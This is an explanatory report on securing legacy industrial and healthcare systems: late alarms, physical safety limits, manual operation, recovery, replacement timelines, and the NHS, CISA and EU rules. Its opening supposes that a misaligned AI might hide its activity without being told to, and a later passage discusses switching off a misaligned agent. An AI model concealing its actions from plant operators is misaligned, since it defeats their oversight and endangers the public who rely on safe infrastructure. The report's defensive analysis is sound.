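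AI intrusions may also become quieter. Better models should make fewer mistakes, and their users can tell them to work more slowly. Attackers have had little reason to avoid detection because so few industrial networks are monitored, but that would change if more operators responded to alarms. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* says some human groups have already moved from broad, noisy scanning to quietly studying how a plant works. Models are also improving quickly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models recently solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaw.

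A misaligned AI might hide its activity without being told to. One that the plant already uses would be even harder to detect, because its commands are part of the normal pattern.

Network layout also affects how easy an intruder is to detect. SANS Institute writes that intrusions into well-structured networks were "slower, louder, and easier to manage". Segmentation gives an intruder more barriers to get past, and each failed attempt is another chance for someone to notice.

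### Alarms that come too late

Even a correct alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. If a tank has one metre of space left and the level is rising by half a metre an hour, it will overflow in two hours. An operator who is an hour's drive away can close the valve in time if the alarm comes after 30 minutes, but not if it comes after 90.

Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, developed a method that owners can use to find situations in which recovery would fail even after an alarm. They tested it on three testbeds for manufacturing, water treatment and chemical processing. In 76% of the attack scenarios that the method generated and validated, detection came too late for recovery. Of the attacks that two existing detectors caught, 72% for one and 80% for the other were already past the point of recovery.

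The researchers were deliberately looking for the worst cases, so these percentages don't predict how often a real plant would fail to recover. The results show that a detector can score well on catching attacks and still prevent little damage. Abbas and colleagues also found a critical problem of this kind at a working fertiliser plant, whose engineers confirmed it. Plants could use such a method to decide where they need earlier alarms, or more spare capacity to give staff time to respond.

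### Physical limits

Engineers can also limit how much harm a process can do, whatever commands its computers send, by adding safeguards that have no software for an intruder to change. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and an overflow pipe carries away extra water.

Suppose a waterworks treats 100 cubic metres of water an hour and adds 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, which takes 100 grams of chlorine an hour. If the pump can deliver 1,000 grams an hour, an intruder could raise the dose to 10 milligrams per litre. A smaller pump that delivers at most 300 grams an hour would keep the dose to 3 milligrams, below the US limit of 4. But if the water flow fell by half while the pump ran at full speed, the dose would reach 6 milligrams, so the plant would also need a device that reduces the chlorine when the flow falls.

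The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine provides some of the best evidence for physical limits. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same programming errors, as Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner describe in a 1993 investigation. The older machine had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, so the error blew fuses instead of overdosing patients. The Therac-25 relied more on software for safety, and patients died. No attacker was involved, but a physical limit works the same way whether a dangerous command comes from an intruder or a mistake.

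A separate safety controller gives similar protection and can handle more complicated conditions than a valve. For example, an automatic shutdown protected the Quebec drinking-water plant in July 2026. But a safety controller is itself a computer, and in 2017 attackers got into the ones at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, which led staff to discover the intrusion, but a more careful attacker might have disabled the protection without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to add mechanical limits as a backup where a failure could kill people.

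Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Engineers start with the few outcomes that would harm an organisation most, work out how an attack on its computers could cause them, and then look for changes that would prevent them. The method suits legacy systems because it doesn't require anyone to find or fix every software flaw. No public study seems to compare accident rates at plants that use it with rates at similar plants that don't.

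Physical limits also have drawbacks. A smaller pump leaves less spare capacity for unusual conditions, and a relief valve can stick if nobody tests it. Limits mainly prevent injury and damage, so they may not prevent an outage. An intruder who keeps triggering a safety shutdown can halt production even though the plant stays safe.

### Running a plant by hand

SANS asked whether organisations could run their critical processes safely for more than 48 hours without their central control systems. Only 15% of respondents said they were fully capable. Another 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% didn't know.

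Forty-eight hours is short compared with many outages. Hinton reports that 31% of ransomware incidents in the survey shut down a facility or system for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. The question also covered only the loss of central control. Running by hand would be harder if an intruder disabled the individual controllers too.

Staffing is one reason manual operation is hard to sustain. Suppose a water company has 40 unstaffed pumping stations and someone has to visit each every eight hours. If one person can visit eight stations per shift, the company needs five people per shift, or fifteen a day. A company with ten trained operators might manage for a day or two on overtime. Some processes are too fast to run by hand at all.

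Senior executives were much more confident than the people who would do the work. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that every executive who answered a separate SANS survey expected production to continue if the office network were fully compromised. 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls, and the rest to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems. The two surveys asked different questions, and SANS didn't publish how many executives responded. Executives also said that only 58% of their attack exercises required plant managers and frontline staff to attend, so many of the people who would run the plant by hand may never have practised.

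In an earlier survey, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity and had practised it. Having a plan for reduced operation is easier than keeping up full manual operation for more than two days, so preparedness has not necessarily fallen since then.

In November 2026, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition cited the 15% figure in a report calling for more resilient infrastructure. The security company owner John Strand responded that such advice is excellent but fifteen or twenty years late, and that its writers often don't understand how hard legacy systems are to isolate or replace (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). His objection is weaker for manual operation than for new equipment, because a plant can practise manual operation on the equipment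 it already has, though it needs enough staff and may lose some production.

### Restoring the control system

Recovery is often slower than operators expect. In the SANS survey, 27% of respondents thought they could restore their most critical facility within a day of an attack that required manual operation or a full rebuild. Among organisations that test their plans every year and fully include control systems in them, 46% did. Both figures are estimates. Hinton cites research by the data-protection company Cohesity, which found that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. Testing may also show some organisations what goes wrong and lead them to lengthen their estimates.

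To rebuild a controller, engineers need a copy of its program that the intruder hasn't altered. If a plant keeps daily backups for 30 days and an intruder has been inside for 42, every backup could contain the intruder's changes. A controller's program may stay the same for years, so the plant can keep an approved copy offline and compare the running program with it. Engineers also need the software that loads the program onto the controller, and that software may run only on an old version of Windows.

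If an attack damages the controller itself, the plant needs a spare. If the model is no longer sold, the plant has to buy spares in advance or search for used ones. SANS asked what would happen if an organisation's main automation vendor disappeared, and 58% of respondents said they would have to shut down or be unable to operate within a year. Some owners of legacy systems have already lost their vendor and can operate only until a part they can't replace fails.

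Knowledge can be as hard to replace as parts. In the survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an attack or put it at severe risk. A retired engineer may be the only person who knows why a pump has to start before a certain valve opens. Writing that down and having someone else try the procedure takes very little effort.

Plants that let AI run their equipment will need the same preparation. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) advises them to stay able to operate without it. Robert M. Lee, who runs Dragos, is mainly concerned about AI vendors failing and about incidents that nobody can explain. His advice applies equally to a misaligned agent, because operators can switch the agent off much more readily if they know how to run the plant themselves.

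## When does replacing legacy systems work?

Replacing a legacy system works best when the new device will receive security updates for as long as the owner keeps it, and when no other equipment forces it to use an old, insecure protocol. Replacement is slow, though. If devices last 20 years and their ages are evenly spread, a rule that covers only new devices still leaves 75% of the old ones in use after five years. Large programmes have published how many devices they replaced, but none seems to have measured whether attacks then fell.

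### What a new device removes and what it can leave

Suppose a waterworks replaces its old pump controller with one whose manufacturer still issues patches. This removes the flaws in the old chip and start-up code. But if the operator screen supports only the old protocol, the new controller must still accept unauthenticated commands, as the old one did.

Many weaknesses also come from how people install a device. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that much of the equipment hit in the 2026 water attacks should never have been online, had a default password or none, and shared a network with office computers. A contractor who connects a new controller to the same modem and keeps its default password recreates the problem. Fixing those mistakes on the old controller would have cost much less than replacing it.

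A new device can also enlarge the attack surface. It may come with a link to its maker's remote monitoring service that the old one lacked, and its software will have undiscovered flaws. Plants often run old and new equipment side by side during the changeover, and if nobody disconnects the old controller afterwards, an intruder can attack either one.

A replacement system still needs patching. Most of the NHS machines that WannaCry infected were running unpatched Windows 7, so replacing every Windows XP machine beforehand would not have protected them.

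### How long turnover takes

If devices last *L* years and their ages are evenly spread, owners replace 1/*L* of them each year. The share of the old stock still in use *t* years after a rule for new devices takes effect is

share remaining = 1 − *t*/*L*

With *L* = 20 and *t* = 5, that is 75%. The result is worse if owners replace devices at random rather than oldest first, because they then replace some that already meet the rule:

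| Years after the rule starts | Oldest 5% replaced each year | Random 5% replaced each year | Oldest 10% replaced each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| 15 | 25% | 46% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 0% |

Replacing devices twice as fast halves the wait but doubles the yearly cost until the old ones are gone. Lawmakers also usually give manufacturers time to prepare. If a rule takes effect three years after adoption, 90% of the old devices are still in use five years after adoption.

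The same arithmetic applies to new devices, which become legacy systems when their support ends. If a maker supports each device for *s* years after purchase and owners keep it for *L* years, the share out of support settles at 1 − *s*/*L*. For devices that last 20 years, five years of support leaves 75% unsupported, and fifteen years leaves 25%. Longer support can therefore reduce this share as much as faster replacement, without stopping plants to change equipment.

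### The NHS and Windows 10

The NHS cut Windows XP's share of its devices from about 5% at the time of the WannaCry attack to 1.8% by January 2018, eight months later. It faced a similar task when Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025.

Digital Health News' *Medical device suppliers stalling NHS upgrade to Windows 11* (2025) reports that one hospital trust, Rotherham, upgraded about 7,000 devices, or 98% of its Windows machines, to Windows 11 in three years. Between 30% and 40% of them needed new hardware, and the rest needed only new software. Arden & GEM's *Over 60,000 devices successfully upgraded to Windows 11* describes a larger programme that took two years.

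The remaining 2% of devices at Rotherham, roughly 140, couldn't move to Windows 11 because suppliers' medical software didn't run on it. One supplier quoted £25,000 to upgrade a three-year-old device. If all 140 cost that much, the bill would be £3.5 million, though many would probably cost less. James Rawlinson, the trust's director of health informatics, complained of spending £34,000 on equipment and having to buy it again three years later. Equipment at that price costs about £11,300 a year if it lasts three years and £3,400 if it lasts ten.

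Rotherham put the remaining devices on an isolated part of its network while it negotiated. Rawlinson compared the trust's position to driving without insurance, because an attack would force it to disconnect those devices, which could leave a cardiology system unable to read pacemakers.

Trusts could also pay Microsoft for extra security updates. Building Better Healthcare's *Is your trust ready for Windows 11?* reports that Norfolk and Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust expected this to cost up to £300,000 in the first year if it didn't upgrade. Microsoft's list price for organisations starts at $61 per computer and doubles each year for up to three years, or $427 in total. That is worth paying to keep an expensive scanner patched while its supplier finishes new software, but not for an ordinary office computer.

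Northern Ireland's health service used network access to enforce the move from Windows 10. According to BSO's *Windows 10 End of Life HSCNI Network Connectivity* (2026), it let Windows 10 machines connect for an extra twelve months and planned to block them from 14 October 2026. A firm date gives users a strong reason to upgrade, but those whose medical software can't run on Windows 11 may lose access.

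These programmes show that a health service can replace most of its ordinary computers in two or three years, though medical devices were the hardest to replace. It's unclear how much safer the move made the NHS, because there appear to be no NHS-wide figures comparing infections or disruption before and after.

### Unsupported edge devices in US agencies

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02, from February 2026, orders US federal civilian agencies to remove routers, firewalls and other edge devices that no longer receive patches. Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026) quotes CISA as calling the threat from such devices "substantial and constant".

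The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* sets out the steps, which give these dates:

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software where a supported version exists, unless that would hinder a critical function |
| 5 May 2026 | Report which devices on CISA's list they have |
| 5 February 2027 | Remove the listed devices that are out of support |
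| 5 August 2027 | Remove every other unsupported edge device they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 | Have a process that finds and removes devices before their support ends |

The first removal deadline is still two months away, and there seems to be no public count of devices removed or money spent. CISA's list is not public, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*, so outsiders can't easily check progress. The agencies bear most of the cost.

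The directive exempts operational technology (OT), so an agency can keep an unpatchable heating controller. The exemption is probably realistic, since staff can replace a firewall in an evening but may need a long shutdown to replace a controller. The controller gains indirect protection if the agency replaces the firewall in front of it.

Private owners have no such deadline. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), written with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urges them to follow the directive voluntarily. It warns that as these devices age, their risks become harder and more expensive to manage.

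### Modernising the American grid

The largest grid programme with published results is probably the US Department of Energy's Smart Grid Investment Grants. From 2010 to 2015, the department contributed $3.4 billion and the electricity industry about $4.5 billion to 99 projects. Utilities installed about 16 million smart meters and automated about 6,500 distribution circuits, the local lines that deliver power to customers.

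The programme improved reliability and efficiency, which were its aims. The utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, estimated that automatic switches let it finish restoring power up to 17 hours sooner after a storm in July 2012.

There is no comparable estimate for security, and it isn't obvious whether replacing the meters improved it. A mechanical meter has no network connection, so a remote attacker can't reach it. A smart meter sends readings over a network, and many can cut off a customer's power remotely. The department required each project to have a cybersecurity plan, but in January 2012 its inspector general reported that three of the five plans it had reviewed were incomplete.

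Smart meters also tend to have shorter lives than mechanical ones. Utilities gained useful functions by replacing simple equipment with computers, but they must now patch or replace millions of devices, whereas the mechanical meters never needed patching. A replacement programme should therefore count the new connections it creates as well as the old devices it removes.

### Rules for new products

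The United States and the European Union both now require manufacturers of some connected products to plan for security updates. Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other connected products, including industrial controllers. The dates below for the Cyber Resilience Act are those the EU adopted in 2024.

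| | Section 524B | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | 29 March 2023 | 11 December 2027 |
| What triggers them | A new application to the FDA | Putting a unit on the EU market |
| Minimum support | No fixed number of years | Five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less |
| Devices already in use | Exempt unless a change requires a new application | Exempt from the design and update rules unless substantially modified |

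Under section 524B, a device maker has to show the FDA how it will find and fix vulnerabilities after sale. It must offer routine patches for known, unacceptable flaws and faster ones for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. It also has to list its device's software components, which would help hospitals find problems like Ripple20.

The US rule applies to applications for FDA authorisation rather than to individual units, so a maker can keep selling an unchanged model that was authorised before March 2023. A hospital could buy a new infusion pump in 2026 that the law doesn't cover. If makers sold only these older models for five years, hospitals would get no closer to having compliant pumps in that time, however many they bought.

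The EU rule closes that gap for the products it covers, because every unit put on the market after the deadline has to comply, even if the design is old. It doesn't cover medical devices, which have separate EU rules. It also exempts spare parts identical to the ones they replace. This lets a plant that can't afford a new system keep repairing its old controller, but it also keeps old systems in use longer.

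Five years is the minimum support period. Makers must also consider how long people will use a product, and the Act recognises that industrial control systems often last much longer than five years. A controller with a 20-year life could get far more than five years of updates if regulators enforce this requirement. But if makers establish five years as the norm, three quarters of such controllers will eventually be out of support at any given time.

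The Act's main benefit for equipment already in use is information about vulnerabilities. Under the adopted timetable, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, including those in products sold earlier, and must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. A plant may then learn sooner that it should disconnect a controller, though the Act doesn't require makers to patch products sold before December 2027.

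### Who should pay?

It seems fair for owners to save up to replace their equipment, since they choose it and decide how long to keep it. But they bear only part of the harm from an attack, so an owner that considers only its own costs will replace too little. Suppose an attack is certain unless a waterworks spends $300,000 to prevent it. The attack would cost the waterworks $100,000 in repairs and the town's residents and businesses $900,000. The spending would be worthwhile for the town but not for the waterworks.

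Makers decide how long to provide patches. Saif Abed, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Digital Health News, argues that clinical suppliers should have ensured their NHS customers could move to Windows 11 at no extra cost. Suppliers reply that regulators require strict checks on software that works with medical equipment, and Rawlinson accepts that these checks are right. Making suppliers pay would encourage them to design devices that are easier to update, but they would also raise their prices, and a company that has gone out of business can't pay.

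Utilities can pass the cost of an upgrade on to their customers, which is easier for large utilities. A $500,000 upgrade costs each of 100,000 customers $5, while a $50,000 upgrade in a town with 500 customers costs each of them $100. In 2023, US federal energy regulators created an incentive that lets electric utilities spread the cost of some voluntary security investments over up to five years. This softens the effect on bills but doesn't help small water utilities.

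The remaining option is government support. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) calls for federal support for water utilities, with stronger defences at large ones and hands-on help for small ones. In Britain, *NHS cyber security concerns raised about move to Windows 11* (Digital Health News) reports that the NHS's capital budget hadn't grown to cover the laptops it bought during the pandemic, which were wearing out just as Windows 10 support ended. Rawlinson wanted national funding for such equipment.

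Germany's Hospital Future Act of 2020 made up to €4.3 billion available for digital projects and reserved at least 15% of each grant for information security. In the trade magazine 24x7, Arnett quotes the head of a medical security company who sees the German approach as a model. Greg Garcia of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry body, replies that one-off payments can't solve a problem that has built up over decades. He seems right, because a hospital that uses a grant to buy a device with five years of support will have to pay again in year six.

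Governments also need to know where their money would do the most good. DFRLab's *OT Cyber Policy* (2024) found that the US government lacked the data to decide which industrial networks to strengthen first. It cites a survey in which 29% of respondents thought the federal government alone was responsible for securing critical infrastructure.

A sensible division of costs would have makers fund patches for a support period they state before the sale, and owners budget for replacement when it ends. Public money would go to small utilities and hospitals whose failure would harm many other people. This doesn't settle who should pay for equipment that owners bought before anyone promised a support period, which is most of the legacy problem.

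### The OT Cyber Coalition's recommendations

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (17 November 2026) draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences for OT, and keeping systems running during disruption. According to The IT Nerd, the report recommends stronger requirements for manufacturers to build security into their products, protections for legacy and unpatchable OT, and better funding for infrastructure operators with few resources.

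The coalition's members include cybersecurity firms and infrastructure operators. Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable founded it in 2022. All five sell security products or services for industrial equipment and would gain customers if governments required or subsidised such protection. That is a reason to ask for evidence that each measure works, particularly the AI-enabled defences, but small waterworks do lack money and staff.

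The coalition's policy director, Michael Garcia, told Starks that its proposed CISA directive on federal OT would also show private owners what to ask of their suppliers. The US government's property agency alone owns or leases about 8,000 properties, many with OT for power or heating. If the agency refused to buy controllers without long support and secure updates, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to offer both to all their customers.

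### What to replace first

Owners can seldom replace everything, so they have to compare what each purchase would achieve. A useful measure is the expected yearly loss that a replacement would prevent, divided by its cost. The loss should be what remains after cheaper protections such as segmentation. In this invented example, each replacement would prevent all of the remaining loss:

| Equipment at a waterworks | Cost to replace | Expected loss per year | Loss prevented per $1,000 |
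|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported internet gateway | $5,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Operator screen on old Windows | $30,000 | $15,000 | $500 |
| Pump controller behind the gateway | $40,000 | $4,000 | $100 |

The waterworks should replace the gateway first, even if the pump controller is much older. It should then recalculate the remaining risks, because a secure gateway also makes attacks on the screen and the controller less likely. If the controller could poison the water and had no physical limit on its dose, the possible harm might be reason to replace it first.

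Few owners can estimate such losses accurately. One security executive describes to Arnett a simpler method for hospitals, which ranks devices by how essential they are to patient care and how exposed they are. Devices that score high on both come first. Another engineer advises planning the removal of devices that nobody can adequately protect. This expert advice isn't backed by test results, but it directs money to the devices whose failure would matter most.

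Replacing equipment early also wastes some of its useful life. Arnett reports that some medical devices cost $1 million to $2 million. If a hospital pays $1.5 million for a scanner that would last 15 years and scraps it after 10, it loses about $500,000 of use, ignoring resale value. It may do better to isolate the scanner for the remaining five years and save for a replacement, provided the scanner can still work off the main network. If the maker offers an upgrade, the hospital may be able to replace only the scanner's computer.

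Before buying a replacement, the owner should ask how long the maker will provide patches, whether the device's cryptography can be changed, and whether the device's secure mode will work with the rest of the plant. If the secure mode won't work with the rest of the plant, replacing the old operator screen first may be better, because it lets every controller connected to the screen stop using the old protocol.
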